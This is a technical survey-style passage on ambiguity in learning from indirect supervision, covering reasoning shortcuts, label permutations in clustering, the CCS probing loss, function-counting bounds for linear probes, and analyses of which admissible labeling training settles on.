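The proofs about deciding whether a shortcut exists and counting shortcuts translate a logical formula into a set of rules with exactly one shortcut for each way of making the formula true. A fast general test for shortcuts would therefore also determine whether a given formula can be true, and nobody knows a fast general method for that problem.

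These results concern the worst case, and a computer search can still work well on particular problems. Takemura and colleagues encode the rules for a solver that can list every valid assignment. Their algorithm confirms that the intended assignment obeys the rules, excludes it, and searches for others. On eight benchmark tasks, the search took at most about half a second, although it was capped at 10,000 shortcuts. Four tasks reached this cap when the assignments didn't have to be one-to-one. Their rules came from only two to eight artificial examples, so a full training set might rule out many of the shortcuts.

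Takemura and colleagues write that the one-to-one assumption loses no generality for deciding whether shortcuts exist, but one of their own tasks is a counterexample. It uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. No one-to-one shortcut exists, but a network can read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get every sum right. The algorithm also supports assignments that repeat names, and the check should include them unless the design forces the network to use every name once.

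When the search finds a shortcut, the repair algorithm chooses an output that the shortcut gets wrong, fixes it at its intended value and searches again. Each round removes at least one shortcut and often many more. In the example with eight valid assignments, fixing the output for 1 also determines the output for 2 and leaves two assignments. (The paper gives four at one point, which is a miscount.) Fixing the output for 0 then leaves only the intended assignment. No strategy can guarantee success with a single label here, because a label has only four possible values, too few to distinguish eight assignments. In the example with three outputs in a cycle, one label is enough.

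Fixing an output requires a concept label, which people hoped to avoid by using rules. On one driving task with 21 outputs, the algorithm had to fix all 21. On two other tasks, with 21 and 8 outputs, it hadn't succeeded after 100 rounds. As Takemura and colleagues describe the algorithm, it fixes a new output in every round, so it should run out of outputs after at most 21 rounds. They relate the failure on the larger task to the difficulty of finding minimal repairs, but that doesn't seem to explain how the algorithm could run for 100 rounds. The experiments may have used a more complicated encoding than the description suggests.

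### What the proofs leave to training

If a single solution is optimal, the training method matters only because some methods may fail to reach it. Yu and colleagues accordingly describe their guarantees as independent of the algorithm, meaning that they apply to any classifier that predicts the shares well.

If several solutions are optimal, the proofs list them without ranking them. The two sums allow 60 readings, but this doesn't mean a network has a 1/60 chance of learning the correct one, because training doesn't choose among them with equal probability. With the same 60 readings, a network could learn the correct one in nearly every run or in none.

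## Objectives that cannot tell class names apart

Some objectives have tied solutions by design, because they contain no information about which class is which. The simplest case is clustering, which sorts examples into groups without labels. A common method, k-means, looks for K groups whose members lie as close as possible to their group's average. Suppose it sorts images of handwritten digits into ten groups. The distances are the same whether we call the group of sevens "7" or "2". There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to give ten names to ten groups, all with the same loss. Choosing one takes about 22 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 3,628,800), which the objective doesn't provide.

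A label permutation renames the classes without changing how the examples are grouped. In a neural network with one output per class, we can do this by swapping the weights that lead to two of the outputs. The resulting network has the same design and the same loss, and its weights are the same size.

Every naming of a given grouping is equally likely if the starting weights of all the outputs come from the same random distribution and the optimizer treats the outputs alike. This is one of the few cases where counting the solutions also gives their probabilities.

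Knowing each class's share of the data can show which name belongs to which group. If 30 percent of the images are sevens and 70 percent are twos, the smaller group is the sevens, but with an even split, group size can't tell them apart. Logical rules can also leave some names interchangeable, as in the examples of Takemura and colleagues.

### Matching names to true labels afterwards

To score a clustering against true labels, researchers have to match each group to a class. The usual score, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Clustering* (2022) calls ACC, is the highest accuracy that any one-to-one match between groups and classes can give. The standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best match from a table of how many examples each group shares with each class, without trying every possible match, of which there are 3,628,800 for ten classes.

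The best match between groups and classes can name a group after a class that isn't its most common one. In an example from *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022), group 1 shares 50 examples with class 1. Group 2 shares 40 with class 2 and 39 with class 3, while group 3 shares 39 with class 2 and 22 with class 3. Taking the largest overlaps first gives 50 + 40 + 22 = 112 correct examples. The best match gives 50 + 39 + 39 = 128, but it names group 2 after class 3 even though more of its members belong to class 2.

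This step uses the true labels of the test set, so the score includes information the model never had. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the probe-training objective CCS, does the same with two classes. It computes the accuracy under both namings and reports the higher one, so a probe that is wrong on 90 percent of the questions scores 90 percent. Someone without labels who chose the naming by coin toss would get 90 percent accuracy half the time and 10 percent the other half.

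Choosing whichever naming scores higher also raises the score of random guessing. Guesses average 62 percent on ten questions, but only 52 percent on 400, the size of most of Burns and colleagues' test sets. A more serious problem can arise if researchers choose the names separately for each dataset. A probe that gets every film review right and every general knowledge question wrong would then score 100 percent on both.

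The score also depends on how groups are matched to class names. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (2026) distinguishes one-to-one pairing from mapping, which lets several groups take the same class name. Mapping can greatly inflate the score when there are more groups than classes. In the extreme case, a method that puts every example in its own group would score 100 percent without grouping anything.

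Some papers add measures that need no matching. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) reports two to cross-check the matched accuracy on 2,048 examples. One is the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of examples belongs together. Such measures still require true labels, and they can't detect a wrong name because renaming the groups doesn't change their scores.

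### A wrong name or a wrong grouping

If the grouping is right, a few labels are enough to correct the names. With ten groups, we need one labeled example from each of nine groups, and the tenth group gets the remaining name. If we draw examples at random from ten equally large classes, it takes about 19 labels on average to cover nine classes.

With two classes and a perfect grouping, one labeled example is enough to determine which group gets which name. If the grouping agrees with the intended one on only 80 percent of examples, relying on one labeled example swaps the names 20 percent of the time, and a majority vote among five swaps them about 6 percent of the time. At 60 percent agreement, reducing this risk to 5 percent takes about 65 labeled examples.

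Swapping the class names can't fix a wrong grouping. In the bag of four where a and b are the real positives, a classifier that marks a and c as positive gets two of the four examples right. If we reverse its labels, it marks b and d as positive and still gets two right. For 600 yes-or-no questions, there are 2^600 labelings, which form 2^599 groupings, each with two possible namings. Without any other information, it would take one bit to determine the naming and 599 to determine the grouping.

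### The CCS loss and its normalization

CCS has both kinds of ambiguity. For each text in a contrast pair, the probe adds a constant b to its weighted sum of activations and turns the result into a probability. Call the two probabilities p₊ for the "Yes" text and p₋ for the "No" text. The loss for one pair is the sum of two terms:

consistency = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)²

confidence = min(p₊, p₋)²

The consistency term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. Two probabilities of 0.5 meet this condition, but their confidence term is 0.25. The confidence term alone would allow two probabilities of 0, for which the consistency term is 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a consistency term of 0.01 and a confidence term of 0.04, for a total of 0.05.

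Burns and colleagues answer the question by averaging p₊ and 1 − p₋. With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.85, and anything above 0.5 counts as "Yes". If the scores are swapped, the average is 0.15 and the answer is "No", but the loss is 0.05 in both cases. The loss pushes the two texts to opposite sides without specifying which side is the true one.

To keep the probe from just reading the last word, Burns and colleagues normalize the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, subtracting each group's average. They also rescale the activations, which they consider less important.

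After the subtraction, both groups of texts have average activations of zero, so a linear probe's average logit equals its bias b for both groups. The probe therefore can't score every "Yes" text higher than its partner, or every "No" text higher than its partner. This rules out answering "Yes" to every training question or "No" to every one, but any other labeling may still be possible.

### Two theorems about arbitrary features

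The theorem of Farquhar and colleagues that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the best possible loss has a short proof. Let h be 1 if a question has the property, such as mentioning an animal, and 0 if it doesn't. Now let the probe give the "Yes" text a score of h and the "No" text a score of 1 − h. The two terms are

consistency = (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0

confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

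because either h or 1 − h is 0. The loss can't be negative, so this probe is optimal, and its answer to each question is h. A real probe's scores never quite reach 0 or 1, but logits of 5 and −5 already bring the loss down to about 0.00004.

The other theorem also covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be converted into one with the same loss and any other set of answers. The proof uses a symmetric version of the confidence term, the square of the smallest of p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋. The conversion keeps the probe's scores wherever it already gives the desired answer and replaces each score p with 1 − p everywhere else, so scores of 0.9 and 0.2 would become 0.1 and 0.8.

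The consistency term doesn't change, because (1 − p₊) + (1 − p₋) − 1 is the negative of p₊ + p₋ − 1 and the square removes the sign. The symmetric confidence term doesn't change either, because the replacement only reorders its four numbers. The average that determines the answer changes from 0.85 to 0.15, so the answer flips. (The conversion fails only if the average is exactly 0.5.)

Renaming the classes flips the answers to all the questions together. Under this theorem, each answer can be flipped separately without changing the loss, so the loss doesn't depend on how the questions are grouped into classes or what the classes are called. For 600 questions, all 2^600 combinations of flips give the same loss.

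### What a linear probe can express

The converted probe must flip its answers to some questions and not others, which a linear probe may be unable to do. A linear probe can always reverse all its answers by changing the sign of its weights and of b, but flipping only its answers to questions about animals is harder.

Both texts in a contrast pair mention the same animal, so a direction in the activations that only records the animal gives them the same score. The probe would need high scores for "Yes" texts with an animal and "No" texts without one, and low scores for the other two. Adding a number for "Yes" to a number for "animal" can't produce these scores, because the two that should be high would have the same sum as the two that should be low.

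*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model may represent such a combination in a separate direction. A linear probe can then read the combination directly, and the combination distinguishes the two texts in a pair even though the animal alone doesn't.

The probe can also express an arbitrary labeling by using small differences between individual questions, if it has enough weights. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of labelings that a linear classifier with n weights can produce for N points:

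C(N, n) = 2 × [the sum of (N − 1 choose i) for i from 0 to n − 1].

The formula is for a classifier without a constant b, which would count as one more weight. The points must also be in general position, meaning that no n of them are linearly dependent.

Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019) explain the proof in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*. They add one point to a set whose possible labelings have already been counted. If the boundary for some labeling can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny rotation puts the point on either side, so that labeling becomes two. Otherwise the new point's side is fixed, and that labeling still counts as one. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N + 1, n) = C(N, n) + C(N, n − 1). The formula follows from this, and for four points and two weights it gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the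 16 labelings.

A classifier with n weights can produce every labeling of N points if N is at most n, and exactly half of them if N is 2n. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes that the fraction drops in a sharp step when n is large. For example, a classifier with one weight for each of the 4,096 activations in a layer of the language model Llama-2-7b can produce about 98 percent of the labelings of 8,000 points, half of those of 8,192 points and about 1 percent of those of 8,400.

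Rotondo and colleagues study pairs that must get the same label and find that all 2^N labelings of N pairs are possible if N is at most n/2, where n is the number of activations. The two texts in a contrast pair must instead get opposite labels, but reversing the sign of one text's activations turns opposite labels into equal ones, so the result still applies. With 4,096 activations, the limit is 2,048 questions.

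Burns and colleagues usually trained on 600 questions. With one prompt per question, this is far below the limit, so a linear probe could express every labeling except the two that normalization excludes. Scaling up the probe's weights could then bring the loss of any of these labelings as close to zero as we like. In their main experiments, however, they used about nine prompts per question, which makes some 10,800 texts, so we can no longer infer from the count alone that every labeling is possible.

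The bigger doubt is whether real data are in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, argue that they usually are not, because they tend to lie near low-dimensional shapes. They prove that the number of possible labelings is at most C(N, r), where r is the number of dimensions the points span.

A linear probe's answer to a question depends only on the difference between the activations of the question's two texts. If the differences for 600 questions spanned only 100 dimensions, the probe could produce at most about 5 × 10^115 of the 4 × 10^180 possible labelings. This would rule out almost every labeling but still leave far too many to identify the intended one from the loss.

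The theorems and the count don't show which probe results from training. Burns and colleagues report that CCS sometimes does well after training on a single contrast pair, though results varied a lot between datasets. Almost any direction can separate one pair, so the constraint can't explain why such a probe answers other questions correctly.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested what each term of the loss contributes, using Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS works well. Probes trained with the consistency term alone had average accuracies of 60 to 70 percent. With the confidence term alone, they reached 81 to 100 percent. Schouten and Bloem's explanation is that a probe can most easily become confident along a direction in which activations vary a lot, and that in these datasets the difference between right and wrong answers is often such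 a direction.

### What settles the name in practice

With the symmetric loss, the probe's random start determines which class gets which name. Farquhar and colleagues draw the starting weights from a distribution centered on zero and set b to zero. Each start is therefore as likely as its mirror image, which leads to the same probe with all its answers reversed. Burns and colleagues train ten probes and keep the one with the lowest loss, but this can't show which naming is correct when mirror images have equal losses.

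The random start can also affect the grouping. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets. On statements about which country a city is in, every probe was about 99 percent accurate after a naming step, so the probes agreed on the grouping. Without that step, about half would presumably have scored 1 percent. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49 to 90 percent, and renaming the classes could not remove that spread.

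Schouten and Bloem also replace the random search with a calculation that gives the same directions every time, so the result no longer depends on the starting weights. The calculation still doesn't determine which class gets which name, because a direction and its opposite solve the equations equally well.

An asymmetric loss can break the tie. The original confidence term is small only when a score is near 0, so scores near 1 do not lower it. If a probe has to give every text the same score k, the loss is (2k − 1)² + k², which is lowest at k = 0.4 instead of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues call this an unmotivated downward bias. In their symmetric version, 0.4 and 0.6 give the same loss.

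The bias can also affect a useful probe. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 have an original loss of 0.05, but the mirror-image scores of 0.1 and 0.8 have a loss of 0.02, because they add up to less than 1. The original loss may therefore be slightly lower for one name, but nothing connects that name with truth. If the activations of the two texts are exact opposites, this difference disappears, because reversing the weights while keeping b the same exchanges the two scores and leaves the loss unchanged.

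A more principled way to name the two groups is to use prompts. Burns and colleagues suggest taking two statements that the probe puts on opposite sides and joining them with "and". One of the two must be false, so the combined statement is false, and the side where the probe puts it is the false side. This needs no labels, but it works only if the language model can judge combined statements and the probe's grouping is about truth. Burns and colleagues describe the method as possible in principle and don't use it in their evaluations. When a language model writes the labels itself, as in the work of Wen and colleagues, the ordinary meanings of "true" and "false" may also favor one naming.

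A few labels are simpler, but we can only use them to name the grouping that the probe has found. COPA is a dataset of questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. CCS averaged 59 percent on it when Schouten and Bloem used the activations at the answer itself. The direction that most clearly separated the two choices tracked whether the event was pleasant. The next direction predicted the correct answer with 70 percent accuracy. We could use labels to decide whether to call the pleasant end of the top direction "true", but the probe would still be sorting the events by how pleasant they are.

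## Theory of how training picks one labeling

A small calculation shows how gradient descent can favor one admissible labeling over another. It is an original illustration, not a published result.

### A calculation with pairs

Suppose every bag is a pair with exactly one positive. If p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities that the two members are positive, the count loss for the pair is

−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

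Training usually starts with logits near zero. A small logit y gives a probability of about 1/2 + y/4, so with logits y₁ and y₂ the loss is approximately

log 2 + y₁y₂/4.

The second term is negative when the logits have opposite signs, so the loss falls as the two predictions move apart, regardless of which one rises.

Now let the network be a linear scorer without a bias, so that each logit is a weighted sum of the example's features. For each pair, let d be the difference between the two members' features and m their average. If the steps are small, gradient descent changes the weights w at the rate Aw, where

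A = (1/8) × mean(dd′) − (1/2) × mean(mm′).

Here dd′ is the table of products of every two entries of d, and the mean is over all pairs. The weights grow fastest along the top eigenvector of A, the direction that A stretches most. Training thus amplifies features that differ within pairs and shrinks features that both members share.

Suppose there are two independent features, the first always 3 or −3 and the second always 1 or −1, and both change sign within every pair. The sign of either feature gives an admissible labeling. Every m is zero, and the entries of d are ±6 and ±2, so the two weights grow at rates 36/8 = 4.5 and 4/8 = 0.5. While the first weight grows tenfold, the second grows by about 29 percent.

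Because of this difference, a feature that contributes less at the start can come to determine the labels. With starting weights of 0.001 and 0.01, the first feature contributes 0.003 to the size of a logit and the second contributes 0.01, so the second feature determines every label. Once the first weight has grown tenfold, the contributions are 0.03 and about 0.013, and the first feature determines every label. If the designers wanted labels based on the second feature, training has replaced the intended labeling with another one.

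The weight on a large feature can grow faster than the weight on a small feature that fits the constraint better. If a feature of size s changes sign in a fraction f of the pairs and stays the same in the rest, its weight grows at the rate (s²/2)(2f − 1). For a feature of size 3 that changes sign in 90 percent of the pairs, the rate is 3.6, about seven times the rate for a feature of size 1 that changes sign in every pair. The other 10 percent of pairs may correct this later in training, when the logits are too large for the approximation to hold.

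The optimizer also affects which labeling the network learns. If it takes steps nine times as large for the second weight, both weights grow at the rate 4.5, and the second feature keeps its lead. The final labeling is then different, even though the loss, the data and the starting weights are the same as before.

When every pair averages to zero, as here, the top eigenvector is the direction along which the within-pair differences vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the same direction without training a classifier, so it is a natural comparison for CCS probes. The calculation applies only to a linear scorer at the start of training. A full network also changes its features, and any bias it has toward simple labelings has to be measured in trained networks.

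### Training on soft labels

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, follow the process to its end for a simple class of models. In abductive learning, a network predicts hidden labels, a logical procedure revises them to fit the constraints, and the network trains on the revised labels. Each round of Gao and Jiang's version has four steps:

1. The network predicts a probability for each label separately.
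2. For every admissible labeling, the procedure multiplies the probabilities of its labels. The sum of these products is the probability that the predictions satisfy all the constraints.
3. Dividing each product by this sum gives every admissible labeling a share. An example's soft label is the total share of the labelings in which it is positive.
4. The network takes one gradient step toward the soft labels.

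Suppose exactly one member of a pair is positive and the predictions are 0.6 and 0.5. The labeling "first positive" has the product 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and "second positive" has 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Dividing each product by their sum gives soft labels of 0.6 and 0.4. If training on these labels lowers the second prediction to 0.4, the products become 0.36 and 0.16, and the first soft label rises to 0.69, so the slight initial preference reinforces itself.

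Gao and Jiang show that the step toward the soft labels is also a gradient step on the semantic loss. Their results therefore apply to training directly on that loss or on the count loss.

One round changes the logits y as follows:

new y = y + ηKR.

R is twice the gap between the soft labels and the predictions, and η is the step size. The Gram matrix K describes how an update on one example changes the logits of the others. For a linear classifier on fixed features trained with ordinary gradient descent, each entry of K is the dot product of two examples' features, so the logits of examples with similar features tend to move together. An optimizer that scales steps differently for different weights changes K.

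A case with two examples shows how much K can matter. Suppose the constraint requires the second example to be positive and leaves the first open. The first soft label then always equals the current prediction, so only the second example produces a push. If K has 1 on its diagonal and a positive number c below 1 elsewhere, each push also raises the first logit, and training always ends with both examples positive. If we replace c by −c, training always ends with the first example negative. The first label therefore depends entirely on how the network relates the two examples.

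### Which labelings are stable

An admissible labeling is stable if training returns to it after any small disturbance. Gao and Jiang prove that, for small enough steps and a fixed K that can move every logit, an admissible labeling is stable exactly when every other admissible labeling differs from it in at least two labels.

The pair with one positive shows why. Suppose the network is nearly certain that the first example is the positive one, with predictions of 0.99 and 0.01, and a disturbance lowers the first prediction to 0.9. The product is now 0.891 for the current labeling and 0.001 for the opposite labeling, which is so small because it requires two unlikely labels at once. The first example's soft label is therefore 0.999, and training restores the prediction.

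Now suppose the only rule is that the two examples can't both be positive. If the second is certainly negative, the first can be either positive or negative. A prediction of 0.9 for the first then gives a soft label of 0.9, and nothing moves the prediction back to its original value.

Two different labelings with the same number of positives in every bag differ in at least two labels, because one example must lose its positive label and another must gain one. Every admissible labeling of a set of bags is therefore stable. This includes the labeling cd in the bag of four where a and b are the real positives, even though cd is wrong about all four examples. But Wen and colleagues' rule that two different answers can't both be correct has no stable labeling. Training can still end at one of its labelings, as in the case with two examples.

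Gao and Jiang also analyze a version of the procedure that raises each product to the power 1/τ before computing the shares, where τ is a "temperature". A τ above 1 makes the shares more even. At temperature τ, a labeling is stable if every rival differs from it in more than τ labels and unstable if any rival differs in fewer. If the closest rival differs in exactly τ labels, stability depends on a further test. By their formula, no labeling of the four-example bag is stable at τ = 2. A higher temperature can thus prevent early commitment, but it doesn't favor the intended labeling.

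### The same eigenvalues can lead to different labelings

If several labelings are stable, the starting point and K determine which one training reaches. The eigenvalues of K measure how strongly it responds to pushes in different directions. Gao and Jiang show that the eigenvalues alone can't predict the result, because the result also depends on which directions are slow.

Their example has four labels in two pairs and three admissible labelings: all four positive, only the first pair negative, or only the second pair negative. Every logit starts at −0.8, so each label has a 31 percent probability of being positive. Of the total probability of the admissible labelings, the all-positive one has 9 percent and the other two have about 45 percent each. All four soft labels are therefore about 0.55, which is above 0.31, so all the predictions rise at first.

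Gao and Jiang then compare three matrices. Each has eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1/6, so training moves one-sixth as fast along one direction as along the other three.

| Slow direction | Labeling that training reaches |
|---|---|
| The difference between the two pairs | All four positive |
| The first pair | First pair negative, second pair positive |
| The second pair | First pair positive, second pair negative |

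With the first matrix, the logits of both pairs rise together and become positive. With the second, the first pair lags behind, and its logits have risen only to about −0.75 when those of the second pair cross zero. At that point, the labeling with only the first pair negative has a share of about 69 percent. The soft labels for the first pair are 0.31, slightly below its predictions of 0.32, so its logits start to fall and keep falling.

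Small changes to the starting point or the matrices don't affect these results. For any number m ≥ 2 of pairs, Gao and Jiang construct m + 1 matrices that have the same eigenvalues but lead from the same starting point to m + 1 different labelings. These constructed cases prove that such differences are possible but don't show how common they are.

Gao and Jiang tested the effect on photographs of cats and birds from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They put 24 images in six bags of four, with one, two or three cats per bag, so 9,216 labelings fit the counts. They trained a linear classifier on fixed features from a pretrained network, starting from 24 different points and using each of four matrices with identical eigenvalues. All 96 runs matched every count, but 93 of them mislabeled at least one image. The four matrices always led to four different labelings.

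Two runs from the same start but with different matrices differed on a median of 10 of the 24 labels. Two admissible labelings drawn at random would also differ on 10 labels on average, so changing the matrix had about as much effect as drawing a new labeling. But two of the four matrices used random directions, which ordinary training doesn't do. On new images, the accuracy of the paired classifiers differed by a median of 11.2 percentage points.

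### When the labels can no longer change

A labeling can become permanent well before the network gives it a probability near one. Gao and Jiang prove that if any two admissible labelings differ in at least two labels, no label will change again once the predictions satisfy all the constraints with probability above one half. This holds even if K changes later, as long as the steps stay small enough and K stays within fixed bounds.

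In the pair with exactly one positive, the first prediction has to pass through 0.5 for the two labels to be exchanged. When it does, the probability of exactly one positive is 0.5(1 − p₂) + 0.5p₂ = 0.5, whatever the second prediction p₂ is. Small enough training steps never lower this probability, so once it is above 0.5, training can't exchange the labels. The same argument works for larger sets of labels, because once all but one of the labels are fixed, at most one value of the remaining label satisfies the constraints.

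The one-half threshold applies to the probability that all bags satisfy their counts together. If six bags are equally likely to satisfy their counts, each needs a probability of about 89 percent to reach the threshold. With 256 bags, each needs about 99.7 percent. Gao and Jiang prove that no lower threshold works in every case, although the labels in a particular run may become permanent before the threshold is reached.

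In their 96 runs, the probability crossed one half after a median of 65 percent of the updates needed to fit the counts with high confidence. They then continued each run in three ways, one of which used a matrix that had led to a different labeling from the same start. None of the 288 continuations changed a label. Switching to a better optimizer at this point would not have corrected the 93 runs with errors.

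### Ending at a labeling that breaks the constraints

Training can also get stuck at an inadmissible labeling, even when the intended labeling is the only admissible one the network can represent. Gao and Jiang show this with pairs of images, where each image shows a bird or a cat and the constraint gives the number of cats in each pair. A count of zero or two determines both labels, but a count of one doesn't show which image is the cat. Because a single classifier labels every image, only the correct labels satisfy all the counts.

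Suppose the classifier calls each bird a cat with probability s and each cat a bird with the same probability. If the mixed pairs have a total weight of ρ in the loss and the same-class pairs have the rest, the loss is

−2(1 − ρ) log(1 − s) − ρ log[s² + (1 − s)²].

With ρ = 0.9, the loss is 0 at s = 0, rises to about 0.78 at s = 0.56, falls to 0.64 at s = 0.885 and then rises without limit. If s starts above 0.56, gradient descent with small steps ends at 0.885, where the classifier picks the wrong label for every image.

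This happens because the soft labels for a mixed pair depend on that pair alone. If the classifier favors the reversed labels, training on each mixed pair reinforces the reversal. As the classifier becomes more certain, it satisfies the mixed pairs almost completely and their effect fades, but the same-class pairs still move it toward the correct labels. The two effects balance at 0.885. Unlike a wrong admissible labeling, this failure can be detected during training, because the loss stays well above zero and the counts of same-class pairs are wrong.

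The wrong resting point attracts training only if ρ is above 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83. If every image is in one same-class pair and all pairs have equal weight, training with up to four mixed pairs per image avoids a wrong resting point from any starting point, provided the features can fit any set of logits. With five or more mixed pairs per image, a wrong resting point exists.

Gao and Jiang tested this on sets of 256 images, with each image in one same-class pair and eight mixed pairs. With ρ = 0.90, close to the 0.89 that equal weights would give, all 96 random starts led to the correct labels. With ρ = 0.98, 25 of the 96 runs reversed all 256 labels. The formula suggests why the weight matters. At ρ = 0.98, the peak that separates the two outcomes is at s = 0.51, so a slight initial lean toward the wrong labels is enough to cause the reversal. This failure may therefore be uncommon from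 ordinary random starts unless the ambiguous pairs dominate the loss.

### SGD against Adam

In their last comparison, Gao and Jiang trained the whole network with standard optimizers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using small batches of data, and Adam also adapts the step size for each weight. Each optimizer trained 32 starting networks on the same batches, drawn from 1,024 cat and bird images in 256 bags of four. Adam matched all the counts in every run, and SGD did so in 28 of 32.

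The two optimizers arrived at different labelings in all 28 cases where both succeeded. They disagreed on a median of 90 of the 1,024 training labels, and their accuracy on new images differed by a median of 4.1 percentage points. Two labelings drawn at random from those the counts allow would disagree on about 427 labels, so the pretrained features probably account for much of the agreement between the networks.

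The wrong labels also lowered accuracy on new images. Gao and Jiang trained reference networks on the true labels from the same starting points. Across the 60 runs that matched every count, accuracy was about one point further below the reference for each extra percentage point of mislabeled training images.

The theorems don't cover this experiment. They assume yes-or-no labels, and the main results also require fixed features and exact updates on the whole dataset. Only part of the lock-in argument extends to labels with more than two values, such as the digits in Xu's experiments.

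### Do independent predictions cause false certainty?

In Gao and Jiang's model, the network predicts each label separately, as most systems that combine neural networks with logical rules do. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argue that this independence assumption makes networks overconfident. Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lights can't both be on. If the network predicts the probabilities p(r) and p(g) separately, the semantic loss is

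−log[1 − p(r)p(g)].

Suppose we want the network to give a 50 percent probability that only the red light is on and a 50 percent probability that only the green light is on. If it predicts 0.5 for each light independently, it also gives a 25 percent probability that both are on, so the loss is about 0.29. The loss can reach zero only if p(r) or p(g) is zero, which means the network is certain one particular light is off. A network that assigns a probability to each combination could give 50 percent to "only red" and 50 percent to "only green" and have zero loss.

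Van Krieken and colleagues prove more generally that independent predictions reach the lowest loss exactly when the values the network is certain about guarantee that the constraint holds, whatever the other values are.

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) object that this traffic-light loss is "truncated" because it includes only examples that obey the rule. The full loss also includes examples that break the rule by having both lights on, and the loss for these examples is −log[p(r)p(g)].

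The two losses train the network very differently. With only rule-obeying examples, lowering either probability never increases the loss, and answering "both lights off" for every image gives zero loss. On examples with both lights on, that answer has infinite loss, and both labels are known. Once the network recognizes a lit red light with a probability of 0.99, the rule also determines that the green light in a rule-obeying image is off, and the loss for that image falls from about 0.68 when p(g) is 0.5 to 0.01 when p(g) is 0.01.

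If each light has its own classifier, which can map "lit" and "unlit" images to on or off, there are 16 possible readings. Eight of them fit the examples that obey the rule, but only the correct one fits once we add an example with both lights on.

Faronius and Dos Martires confirmed the difference in an experiment that used images of the digit 1 for lit lights and 0 for unlit ones. With the full loss, two independent networks learned all four combinations correctly. With the truncated loss, they predicted that both lights were off for every input.

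A single network with one output for each combination did worse, even with the full loss. It mostly predicted the same combination for all inputs that obeyed the rule. Faronius and Dos Martires relate this to a theorem by Zombori and colleagues about networks with a single linear layer, where the admissible output that starts with the highest probability becomes more probable relative to the others at every step. So the more flexible network was also prone to unwarranted certainty, and it lacked the separate classifiers that made the individual lights learnable.

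Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) reply in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that the full traffic-light task has no reasoning shortcut, so certainty does no harm there. They use a task where the network sees two images of the digits 0 and 1, and the label records whether the digits differ. Training includes both labels, so the objection about a truncated loss doesn't apply. The task is two-bit parity, so a single classifier can swap 0 and 1 in both images without changing the label. All 20 runs learned to predict the label, but 11 learned the swapped digits.

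As with the traffic light, an independent network can't express this ambiguity and still satisfy the rule. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that independent predictions can express every possible weighting of the alternatives only if each input has at most two possible readings, and these differ in a single concept. This fits Gao and Jiang's stability condition, since a network can stay uncertain without penalty between alternatives that differ in one label, but must commit to one when they differ in more.

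But removing the independence assumption isn't enough. Van Krieken and colleagues also tested a joint network, which has one output per combination, and an autoregressive network, which predicts one digit and then uses it to predict the other. They paired each network with either the semantic loss or a "uniform" loss that rewards equal probabilities for all allowed combinations. The calibration error in the table measures the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. All figures are averages in percent.

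| Network and loss | Traffic lights: concept accuracy | Traffic lights: calibration error | Different digits: concept accuracy | Different digits: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic | 99.9 | 0.2 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Joint, semantic | 69.3 | 29.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| Autoregressive, semantic | 99.9 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Independent, uniform | 46.3 | 30.2 | 46.3 | 28.7 |
| Joint, uniform | 75.7 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
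| Autoregressive, uniform | 88.8 | 15.0 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

With the semantic loss, the autoregressive network did no better than the independent one on the task with different digits. Its 45 percent accuracy is an average of runs that got nearly every digit right and runs that got nearly every digit wrong. So the independence assumption, which makes it impossible to express the ambiguity, isn't the only cause of false certainty. A network that can express the ambiguity may still learn only one reading.

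Faronius and Dos Martires are right that the original traffic-light example doesn't show a problem with the full loss. But their experiment used a task where only one reading fits, so it doesn't show that independence is harmless when several do. The uniform loss made the joint and autoregressive networks much less overconfident on the ambiguous task. But on the traffic lights, where the data determine the answer, it reduced the autoregressive network's concept accuracy from 99.9 to 88.8 percent.

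## Measurements of which labelings networks prefer

The theory so far covers small models and networks with fixed features. Researchers have also measured which labelings full networks tend to learn, mostly in ordinary training, where every example has a label. They choose what the labels depend on and then check how the trained network labels new images.

### The agreement score

In *Task Discovery* (2022), Atanov, Filatov and colleagues kept the network fixed and searched for labelings on which it generalizes. Most research instead starts with a labeling and looks for a network that generalizes on it.

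A labeling's agreement score is the share of new images on which two networks give the same answer after training on the same labeled images, with different random starting weights and a different order of the data. If the networks pick up a pattern in the labels, both extend it to new images in the same way. If the labels are random, each network memorizes them and in effect guesses on new images, so on a yes-or-no question the two agree about half the time.

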